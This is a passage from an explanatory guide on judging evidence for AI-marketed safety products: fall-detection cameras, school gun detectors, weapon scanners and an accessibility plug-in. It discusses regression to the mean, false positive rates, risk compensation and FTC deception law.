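| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is easier) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability rating (0–100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Only the difference in expected performance was statistically clear. Part of that difference comes from the question's wording, because the students had heard about all three rounds and had to say how they would do "compared to the other configurations". Anyone who believed the briefing would have rated the ordinary mouse lower. The study was also too small to detect a slight effect on actual performance.

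In interviews afterwards, students called the "predictive AI" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to move their hand as far. No one suspected a trick, even when asked. Yet the workload and usability questionnaires they filled in after each round showed no improvement. The questionnaires were therefore more reliable than the interview comments, which are the kind a company would print in an advertisement.

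Users won't always notice when a tool makes no difference. Von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated their own performance higher after using imaginary AI, although they had done no better. A computer mouse is familiar and responds at once, so users have a fair chance of noticing that nothing has changed. The manager of a care home with fall-detection cameras gets much less feedback.

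### Why falls can drop after a home buys cameras

SafelyYou advertises an 82% reduction in falls within 90 days among residents who have already fallen. Some reduction is likely in this group with or without a camera, because falls are partly bad luck and these residents have recently had some. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that 1,000 residents each fall once every 90 days on average, at random. In any 90-day period, about 632 of them will fall at least once, averaging 1.58 falls each. Over the next 90 days, those same 632 people will average one fall each, a drop of 37%, even though their risk of falling hasn't changed. In general, the drop is e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number of falls per resident in the period. If residents fall only once a year on average, the drop is 78%.

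Real residents differ in their risk, and those who have just fallen are more likely than others to fall again, so the drop is smaller. Even so, regression to the mean could account for anything from a small part of the 82% to most of it. Finding out how much would require a comparison group of similar residents who had also just fallen but had no camera.

A bad spell can affect a whole home in the same way, and it can also prompt the staff to make changes. Both may have happened in SafelyYou's 2016 pilot, in a Californian home for people with dementia. Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues report in *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* (2017) that the home had 11 falls in May and 7 in June, before the cameras went in. It then averaged 12 a month in July and August and had 2 in September.

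For the first seven weeks, the managers hardly looked at the videos. Then a camera recorded a resident who lay on the floor for almost three hours before anyone came. The managers started to review falls, moved furniture that people might trip over, and had staff check on high-risk residents every hour at night instead of every two hours. One woman had 10 of the 16 falls on video, so a change in her condition alone could have changed the total a lot.

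The videos may well have helped, since they showed staff how people fell. But AI contributed little, because researchers picked out the falls and the company was still developing its detection software. Bayen and colleagues asked for larger studies, randomised if possible.

Success stories are even weaker evidence. SafelyYou promotes a case study of eight homes that went 126 days without an emergency-room visit caused by a fall. A company can choose which homes to feature and when to start counting. The 126 days were also in 2020, when COVID-19 gave every home a strong reason to keep residents out of hospital.

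### What NAD accepted and rejected

NAD, the American advertising industry's review body, examined SafelyYou's claims on its own initiative and closed the case in August 2026. According to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an account of the decision by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, the company submitted five years of data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, peer-reviewed papers, case studies, economic models and satisfaction surveys.

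NAD still found that the evidence didn't support the unqualified claim "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". The studies linked use of the system to better results, but SafelyYou acknowledged in its own report that "no causal attribution" could be drawn from them. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Chance is a negligible source of error with 143,000 falls, but if homes tend to buy cameras after a bad year, or reorganise their night shifts at the same time, the comparison is just as biased with 500 homes as with 50.

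The product also gives customers access to clinical experts who review falls, join staff meetings and help to write care plans, so even a perfect trial of the whole package couldn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) lists the supported claims. One stated that the system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%" and fall-related emergency-room visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve". Kilpatrick Townsend explains that the National Advertising Division accepted this claim because SafelyYou had limited it to communities that use the product.

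This seems inconsistent with the reason for rejecting the broader claim. Both claims use the causal phrase "proven to reduce", and the words added to the narrower one specify whom it covers but not what the reduction is measured against. A buyer should read the 40% as a description of what happened in customers' homes, not as a forecast of what the cameras would do in another home.

NAD also found support for the claim that the system detects falls "with over 99% accuracy", but recommended that SafelyYou disclose the basis for it, including that it came from a single study. It accepted that the system alerts staff within seconds and gives one false alarm per sensor every two years, which means about one every two weeks in a home with 50 sensors. It recommended dropping the claim of "industry-leading capabilities and reliability" because reliable comparisons were lacking. SafelyYou agreed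 to comply.

### From detection to a better outcome

SafelyYou's evidence was stronger on what the cameras do than on how residents benefit. A camera helps only if it detects the fall, the alert reaches someone, that person comes, and the resident ends up better off than she would have been without it. Each of these steps needs its own study.

| Step | What to measure | Study that tests it |
|---|---|---|
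| Detection | Share of all falls that the camera recognises | Compare its record with that of people who watch the full video from a sample of rooms |
| Alert | Share of detected falls that reach someone on duty, and how fast | Stage falls during ordinary shifts and time the messages |
| Action | Time until somebody helps | Switch on the alerts in different homes at different times, in random order, and record the wait throughout |
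| Better outcome | Injuries, hospital stays and deaths, and falls if the aim is prevention | Assign homes at random to the product or to usual care |

SafelyYou has studied the action step, though without a control group. In *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021) followed 66 residents of six homes for ten months. For the first two months, cameras recorded falls but staff didn't regularly see the videos. For the next four, staff reviewed the videos every week. For the last four, they also got a phone call as soon as the system detected a fall.

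The average wait for help dropped from 35.3 minutes to 15.9 with the weekly reviews, and to 7.0 with the calls. More than two-thirds of the improvement came before the calls began. The median wait went from 7.6 minutes to 2.4 and then to 2.8, which suggests that the calls made no difference to a typical fall. They probably helped in the worst cases. In the first two months, 8 of 26 residents who fell spent more than an hour on the floor, and none of 141 did after the calls began.

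Complete video was available for only 253 of the residents' 436 falls. Some of the rest happened in bathrooms and common areas, which had no cameras, and Wi-Fi gaps left others without complete video. A camera can therefore recognise 99% of the falls in front of it and still miss a large share of all falls.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose that out of 100 falls, 60 happen in view of a camera. The system detects 59 of them, 56 alerts reach someone, and staff arrive within ten minutes in 43 cases, about the rate in the 2021 study. But at least half of the residents in that study got help within eight minutes before staff used the videos. If the same is true here, at least 28 of the 56 would have had prompt help anyway, so the product adds prompt help in at most 15 of the 100 falls.

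Bayen and colleagues didn't measure complications from lying on the floor, so their study doesn't show whether those 15 people are healthier as a result. They cite a 2019 study in which residents with the system made 72% fewer emergency-room visits on average. SafelyYou cites the same study for its advertised 80%. Bayen and colleagues credit the drop to staff watching the video, which helped them judge who needed to go to the hospital. Avoiding the emergency room may spare residents a miserable night, but it isn't evidence of fewer injuries, and a researcher would also have to check that nobody who stayed at home was badly hurt.

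In software, too, large gains in activity lead to smaller gains in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The number of apps also grew, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern at 718 firms. After a firm adopted AI agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but finished work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Colleagues still had to review the extra code, and reviews took longer.

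Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, over the same months. The same method would suit fall cameras where a randomised trial isn't possible. Researchers can use homes that install cameras next year to estimate what would have happened this year in the homes that already have them. The comparison works only if fall rates in both groups were following the same trend beforehand, so a home that buys cameras because it had many falls one winter would still distort the result.

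Researchers can run proper trials in this field. *Preventing Falls in Older Adults in Care Facilities* (Ha and Nayak, 2026) summarises research on 68,964 residents that compared measures such as exercise and vitamin D with usual care. But a review of 55 hospital trials, excerpted in NeuRA's *Falls Research* (2026), rated most of them at high risk of bias, mainly because researchers can rarely hide from people which treatment they are getting.

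Cameras also complicate the comparison because they reveal falls that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the 2016 pilot, staff had missed 3 of the 16 falls on video. A home with cameras could therefore appear to have more falls than a home without them, even if it was safer. A better measure would be one that doesn't depend on the cameras, such as the number of broken hips.

### Wasted effort

Some products result only in wasted effort, meaning that people spend money, time and attention for no measured gain, but nobody is misled or injured. As far as anyone knows, the developers in METR's 2025 trial are an example. Even on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they were free not to use it. They mostly chose to use it, and they misjudged the result without anyone misleading them. At the slowdown measured in the trial, someone doing ten two-hour tasks a week would have lost almost four hours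 a week.

A care home that has never counted its residents' injuries can't tell whether its cameras are a waste, and a small study that finds no difference may have missed a real one. It makes sense to treat wasted effort as a drawback of a product, and as harm only if it takes time away from something that was keeping people safe.

Buyers tend to overlook the staff time a tool takes up because it doesn't appear on an invoice. If a nurse spends 15 minutes reviewing the video of each fall and a home has 12 falls a month, the reviews take 36 hours a year. They may be worth the time if they show which chair people keep slipping from. If they don't lead to any changes, the nurse could have used those hours to look in on residents at night.

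## Work out who is hurt when the product fails

A care home that buys useless fall-detection cameras itself loses money and nurses' time. But a false alarm from a school's gun detector can harm a student who had no say in the purchase.

A safety product can fail without harming anyone. If a school would otherwise have had nothing and nobody relied on its camera, the camera does no harm when it misses a gun. But it does harm if the school gave up something better to buy it, or if people took less care because it was there. The table lists the main ways a safety product can hurt somebody.

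| Route to harm | Who usually bears it | What a buyer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Someone who didn't choose the product, such as a student whom police search | What happens after an alarm, and who can stop it |
| Miss | People who counted on an alarm | What they would have done without the product |
| Displaced protection | Everyone the better protection would have covered | What the buyer dropped, or never bought, because of the product |
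| Risk compensation | Users and the people around them | How much more risk they take |
| Side effects | Anyone the product records, delays or annoys | What it does on days when nothing happens |

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for guns. When an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image and decide whether to forward it to the school district. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The monitoring service costs the district about $5 per student a year.

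On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
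| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The safety staff had therefore dealt with the false alarm within two minutes, and the call that brought the police came 11 minutes later. The students' legal complaint, as retold in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), alleges that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon. According to the complaint, one officer said "It's the Omnilert", and another thanked the boys for not running away.

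Nobody fired, but with several guns drawn and four frightened teenagers, the stop could easily have ended much worse. The following month, Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the police came even though an alert had been cancelled. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message saying the alert was cancelled. The principal said she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

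Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. Only the district's safety department could validate or cancel it. Other administrators received such alerts for what Baltimore County Public Schools called "awareness purposes", but a principal who sees what looks like a student with a gun is likely to act. The district's spokesperson at first said the principal had followed protocol. A week later, the district said administrators with concerns would contact its safety director or executive director of schools directly. The investigators could not confirm that principals had received in-person training, because the district supplied no attendance logs.

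### Was it the software, the interface or the procedure?

The television station WMAR reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said "the program did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. That is a fair defence of the district's safety staff, who judged the image correctly, but a less convincing defence of Omnilert, because the company's own reviewers had already looked at the image and passed it on.

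In *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025), Omnilert's spokesperson said the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and still looks like one to most people. Police showed the image to Allen, who said "It looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert would not release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake. The inspector general found that the position and angle of Allen's hand and reflections from the object he was holding had contributed to the alert, which the bag alone hadn't triggered.

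Kenwood needed several failures in a row, and each has a different remedy.

| Where it failed | What happened | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It scored a harmless object as a probable gun | A better model, or a higher threshold at the price of more misses |
| Omnilert's review | Staff forwarded the image | A second reviewer, or a longer look at the video |
| Interface | The cancellation came as a text message that was easy to miss | The word "cancelled" across the image itself |
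| Procedure | The principal could start a police response after the safety staff had ruled one out | Alerts only for those who decide, and a check of the alert's status before police set out |

Only the first remedy needs better AI. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts from the same product only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director told Griffin. He also said the county had had no false positives. But he described contacting the parents of children flagged while playing with toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count an alert as false just because there was no gun.

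Even if the procedure was at fault, the seller, Omnilert, also bears some responsibility, because it designed the messages and could have foreseen that a worried principal would zoom in on a picture. Nest's smoke detector had a similar flaw, since people could silence it by accident.

The inspector general also concluded that the system "did not show any bias" because the software detects objects and takes no account of race or gender. That is weak evidence on whether Black students are more likely to suffer a false alert. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for example if it handles dark skin or poor light badly. Checking for this requires comparing its errors across groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer because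 the question is about the procedure.

A second false alert soon followed in the same county. In November 2025, staff relocated students at Parkville High School while police searched the building and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

On 17 November 2026, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the school system had no adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that Omnilert was negligent. No court has ruled on these allegations. Besides damages, the students want an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar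 systems until it has adequate ways to verify alerts, pass on cancellations and train staff. They are asking mainly for a better procedure, and the order wouldn't require the software to make fewer mistakes.

### Why "over 99% false positives" is wrong

The complaint also alleges, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county's schools were false positives. According to Matthews, the inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

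Suppose the district received 4,000 alerts in those two years, an invented number consistent with the "thousands" reported by The Baltimore Banner. The software would then have flagged 100,000 objects. Omnilert's staff would have dismissed 96,000 of them, and fewer than 40 of the 4,000 alerts would have required the police.

So more than 3,960 alerts did not need a police response, but they weren't necessarily all mistakes. Some were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and a school may well want to know about a realistic toy gun. Even if all of these alerts had been wrong, 99% would be the share of alerts that were wrong, not the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that set off an alert, so calculating it also requires counting the harmless cases that didn't.

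Nobody has published that total, and it depends on what counts as a case. If each camera counts as one case per day, 7,000 cameras produce about 5.1 million cases in two years, and 3,960 needless alerts give a false positive rate of about 0.08%. If every person who walks past a camera is a case, the rate is probably far lower. If the false positive rate were actually 99%, the system would raise an alert for almost every student holding a phone.

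The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Real guns are so rare in school footage that most objects with high scores may be harmless, so the score shouldn't be read as the chance that a gun is present.

The system can still be unsafe even with a low false positive rate. In the invented example, the safety staff receive five or six alerts a day and have to cancel nearly all of them. If one cancelled alert in 1,000 reached the police anyway, the county would have about four needless armed responses in two years. The figures also leave out misses, since a gun the software fails to detect produces no alert.

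### The undetected gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert, which raised no alarm before the shooting. The district and the company agree on this but explain it differently.

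A district spokesperson said the next day the shooter had been too far from the cameras (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). "There's no foolproof solution for any of this," he added. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the cameras could not see the gun and that the system had not malfunctioned (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*).

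In a later, fuller account, reported in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said that school officials had chosen to run the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, which Omnilert offers as proof that the system worked.

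That is good evidence that the software was running and could recognise a gun in plain view, but it doesn't show whether the software would have recognised this pistol at the shooter's distance. If Omnilert's account is correct, the camera coverage was at fault, but the students were just as unprotected as they would have been with bad software. Baltimore County's system made the opposite error and reported a gun where there was none. An accuracy figure for the software alone isn't enough to judge either case.

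Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools that detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible, and that the installer set up and positioned the cameras negligently. Neither allegation has been proved. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) points out that the failure-to-warn claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed.

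A working alarm might not have saved anyone. Fraser says the system detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds. But Omnilert believes the shooter kept his pistol hidden until he opened fire. If so, even a perfect alarm would have come at about the time of the first shot, probably too late to prevent it, though it might have helped the police find him.

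A gun-detection system could raise an alarm in time for staff to lock the doors if an attacker carried a rifle openly towards the building. Nashville's spokesperson said that Omnilert would have been activated in the city's 2023 Covenant School shooting, where the attacker came from outside. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union therefore went too far when he told CNN that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting" because attackers usually hide their guns until they are about to use them. But Marc Zimmerman, a firearm-injury researcher at the University of Michigan who sees no reason not to use the technology if it is affordable, agrees with Marlow that no data show it prevents shootings.

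Whether Omnilert left Antioch's students worse off therefore depends largely on what the district would have done without it. The school had no traditional metal detectors on the day of the shooting, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. A metal detector can find a pistol under a jacket, which a camera can't. If officials decided against metal detectors because they had already spent about $1 million on AI cameras, the cameras kept students from getting better protection. Nobody has shown that this happened, and many schools without AI cameras have no metal detectors either.

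### Scanners that flag binders and miss knives

Within days of the shooting, Nashville began installing walk-through scanners from Evolv Technologies at Antioch. Two months earlier, the FTC had accused Evolv of deceiving schools by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners.

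The complaint describes how one school went from a missed weapon to frequent false alarms. In October 2022 the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of 1,000 students set off the scanner each morning and each search takes 30 seconds, the searches take more than four hours of staff time a day. A school can't keep that up for long, so it will either search less carefully or turn the sensitivity back down and miss more weapons.

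Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but told customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and other ways to divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the product more like an ordinary metal detector, which costs less. The extra cost can leave a school on a fixed budget less protected, because the same money could have paid for another guard or a second entrance check.

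According to NBC Chicago, Evolv replied that the inquiry was about how its past marketing had described the technology. The settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt, but it gave certain schools 60 days to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right to cancel matters for safety as well as money, because a school locked into a multi-year contract has a strong incentive to keep using a scanner it no longer trusts. It was also the most disputed part of the settlement. FTC commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the cancellation right.

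Many schools apparently didn't want to cancel. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman describe a customer who planned to keep his scanners and hoped to buy more. He may have good reason to be satisfied, but his testimonial, like others, is poor evidence that the product works.

A pilot at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania did much less damage, although the detector seems to have been worse. CurvePoint, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, had installed sensors for its Wi-AI system near the school's entrances. The sensors measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and the software looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. It often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95%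 accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%" and switched it off.

CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. This is a reasonable reply, and the school had treated it as a test. The school still had its older walk-through detector, which could detect a weapon that Wi-AI missed. The district will also get its money back.

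The pilot might have been more dangerous if it had met its target. At 95% accuracy, Wi-AI could have become the school's main security system. Weapons are so rare that a machine that never raised an alarm would also reach 95%, so the school could have replaced a working detector with a useless one.

During the pilot, the system also kept collecting training data on students after they had entered the building. CurvePoint says that Wi-AI can track movement without storing information that identifies anyone, and there is no sign that the data hurt a student. Still, the students contributed to a commercial product that gave them no protection.

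### Visitors who can't use the website

Website owners who want to make their pages usable for people with disabilities can pay a developer to repair the code, or they can install a plug-in. The company accessiBe sold an AI-powered plug-in, accessWidget, that it claimed could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year.

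The FTC alleged in its complaint that in a number of cases the plug-in failed to make menus, headings, tables, images and recordings accessible to people with disabilities. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud and lets them move around it using headings and labels. If a clinic's menu has no usable labels, a blind patient may be unable to book an appointment.

The plug-in makes the patient worse off only if it interferes with the screen reader or if the clinic would otherwise have repaired its site. Repair was a realistic alternative for some of accessiBe's customers, because they were paying to get a compliant website. An owner who believes that $490 has solved the problem has no reason to hire a developer, and one who can see the page and use a mouse won't notice that anything is wrong.

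This makes complaints from disabled visitors especially valuable, but the owner may not receive them, because someone who can't use a site may also be unable to use its contact form. Reviews can mislead the owner too. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had presented third-party articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the people behind them. The final order, from April 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and prohibits it from making misleading claims. The order doesn't fix customers' websites, so an owner who relied on the plug-in should ask a few people who use screen readers to try the site's main tasks with the plug-in and then without it.

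### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

A product can also leave people worse off by making them feel safe. Suppose that someone is exposed to a danger *n* times a year, and that each exposure carries a small risk *p*. Without the product, they can expect *np* accidents a year. The product cuts the risk of each exposure by a share *e*, but the user responds by increasing the number of exposures by a share *r*. The expected number of accidents is now:

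*n*(1 + *r*) × *p*(1 − *e*)

This is lower than *np* only if (1 − *e*)(1 + *r*) is less than 1. Dividing by (1 − *e*) and subtracting 1 gives the break-even point:

*r* < *e*/(1 − *e*)

Suppose an old man spends ten hours a day alone, and his family buys a fall camera. The danger is that he falls and lies on the floor for hours. If the camera halves that risk for each hour alone, then *e* = 0.5 and the break-even point is 0.5/0.5 = 1, or a 100% increase in his time alone. His family could leave him alone for up to 20 hours a day before he was in more danger than at the start. If the camera cuts the risk by only a tenth, then *e* = 0.1 and the break-even point is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. An extra 67 minutes alone each day would cancel the benefit.

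Weak products are therefore the most likely to increase risk, and exaggerated advertising makes this worse because people respond to the protection they think they have. Suppose the family believes that the camera halves his hourly risk, so they leave him alone for 15 hours instead of ten. If they are right, his total risk falls by 25%, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the camera cuts the hourly risk by only a tenth, his total risk rises by 35%, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

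The formula assumes that the extra hours are no more dangerous than the old ones, which may be false if they are at night. It also leaves out the benefits. The man may enjoy his independence, and an artist who posts more pictures because of a cloaking tool may find more clients. Either could reasonably accept a higher risk if they knew about it, but a bystander who bears part of the risk gets none of the benefit.

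Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Two artists, for example, put their work back online because of cloaking tools. But nobody seems to have measured *r* for any of these products. The effect on families with fall cameras is an assumption, and the hours in the example are invented.

It is also only an assumption that schools relax other precautions after buying such software. Henin's lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's marketing gave administrators a false sense of security, according to Security Business. But there is no public evidence that Nashville relaxed any other precaution after its purchase. The day after the shooting, its spokesperson listed check-in systems, security vestibules, shatter-resistant film, police officers in schools and safety drills.

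There is better evidence that alerts change the behaviour of the people who respond to them. In 2021, the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* examined a system of microphones meant to detect gunshots. Police who responded to its alerts rarely found evidence of a gun crime, though the alerts weren't necessarily false, since a real shot may leave nothing to find. But the inspector general found that the technology had changed how some officers treated people in areas with frequent alerts. This isn't risk compensation, because the officers changed their behaviour but the harm fell on residents, including people who had nothing to do with any particular alert.

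A buyer can measure changes in behaviour by keeping a few records before and after the purchase. A family can note how many hours the father spends alone, and a school can note how many staff watch the entrances and how often they search bags. If those numbers change, the buyer can put the change into the formula, along with a cautious estimate of *e* from independent tests instead of the advertised figure.

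## Decide whether buyers were deceived

If an ad exaggerates what a fall-detection camera can do, and a family leaves an old man alone for longer because of it, he is in the same danger whether the maker lied or made a mistake. A regulator can make the maker withdraw the claim in either case, but the maker risks prison only if it lied.

Suppose the seller advertises that the camera detects 99% of falls, but it actually detects 80% in people's homes. The seller could have been in any of four states of mind when giving the wrong number.

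| State of mind | How "99%" got into the ad | Can the FTC call it deceptive? | Can it be fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An independent laboratory mislabelled its recordings, and the maker had no way to know | Yes, if it proves the figure false | No |
| Carelessness | The maker copied the figure from its software supplier without asking about the test | Yes | Usually not |
| Indifference to the truth | The maker picked a number one point above its rival's | Yes | Often, as recklessness |
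| Knowing falsehood | The maker's own trial had found 80% | Yes | Yes |

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A marketing department that picks a number because it sounds good is closer to bullshitting than to lying.

A buyer can't observe a maker's state of mind but can ask where its claimed figure came from. A maker that made an honest mistake can produce the laboratory's report. A careless maker can produce only its supplier's brochure, and one that didn't care whether the figure was true has nothing to show. A maker that lied has a document showing it knew the figure was false, but usually only a court or a whistleblower can get hold of it.

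### Which state of mind the law requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Citing court decisions, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) defines deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decision. The seller's state of mind isn't part of this test, and the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who fell for the claim.

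This is why even an honest error can count as deception. The laboratory report is a good defense if the FTC says the maker advertised without a reasonable basis, but it doesn't help the maker if the FTC can prove that the figure is false.

Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on the defendant's state of mind. In civil securities fraud cases, American courts generally require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Wire fraud, which covers schemes carried out by phone or over the internet, requires an intent to defraud, though many courts let a jury infer that intent from reckless indifference to the truth. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

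A practice can be unfair even if the seller made no false statement and had no wrongful intent. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Suppose a camera maker cuts its costs with an update that turns off alerts between midnight and six, and tells nobody. Someone who falls during those hours could lie on the floor until morning, and the family can't guard against a gap it doesn't know about. If the maker had written to every family a month earlier and offered refunds, most could have avoided the injury, and the case for unfairness would be much weaker.

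### An eavesdropping service that didn't eavesdrop

Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". It was supposed to pick up conversations near smart devices, identify people talking about a product and show them ads in an area the business had chosen. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. It said Cox and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that the service didn't accurately place ads in the chosen areas.

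The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the final orders of August 2026 require Cox to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The money should help customers recover some of what they spent. The firms neither admit nor deny the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

The product would have done more harm if it had worked. The FTC said that collecting people's conversations without adequate consent would have broken the law. Because the product didn't work, the victims were businesses that overpaid for email lists, and it did not reduce anyone's privacy at home.

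The case also shows how little the FTC has to prove about what a seller knew. The FTC accused MindSift and 1010 Digital Works of supplying Cox with misleading marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Cox's claims to customers would have been deceptive even if Cox had believed everything its suppliers told it.

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox case as the FTC's thirteenth about exaggerated or invented AI since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so companies that buy AI products have reason to follow them. The article also explains that, without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order against Cox and then bring a second case in federal court to get customers their money back.

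### Earnings claims and refund promises

The most harmful claim a company makes about an AI product may have little to do with the AI. Air AI sold software and business opportunities built on conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small firms. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC alleged that the company told buyers they were likely to earn substantial income, misrepresented its refund and buy-back guarantees, and made unsupported claims about its products' performance. A proposed order would impose an $18 million judgment and ban the company and its operators from selling business opportunities.

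The earnings claim could still be false even if the software holds a perfect conversation. Suppose one customer in 100 makes $500,000 a month and the other 99 make nothing. An ad that gives average earnings of $5,000 a month is accurate, but a reader will take it as a forecast of their own income, and for 99 of the 100 customers that forecast is $5,000 too high. The seller needs evidence of what a typical buyer earns.

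In another case, Growth Cave falsely claimed that its program would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that users had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to potential customers by hand. Unlike the owners of a fall camera, buyers would notice the problem in their first week, but they would already have paid.

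A large judgment doesn't guarantee refunds either. DiResta describes FBA Machine, which promised income from online shops run with AI-powered software and allegedly took more than $15 million from customers. The settlement imposed a $15.7 million judgment but suspended part of it because the defendants couldn't pay.

### When the seller knew

Kubient sold a tool called KAI that used AI to detect fraud in online advertising, such as fake views. In 2024 its founder and former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The company had reported about $1.3 million in revenue for tests of KAI that it never ran. The conviction is strong evidence that he deceived investors, but it doesn't show whether KAI could detect ad fraud, because he lied about whether the tests took place.

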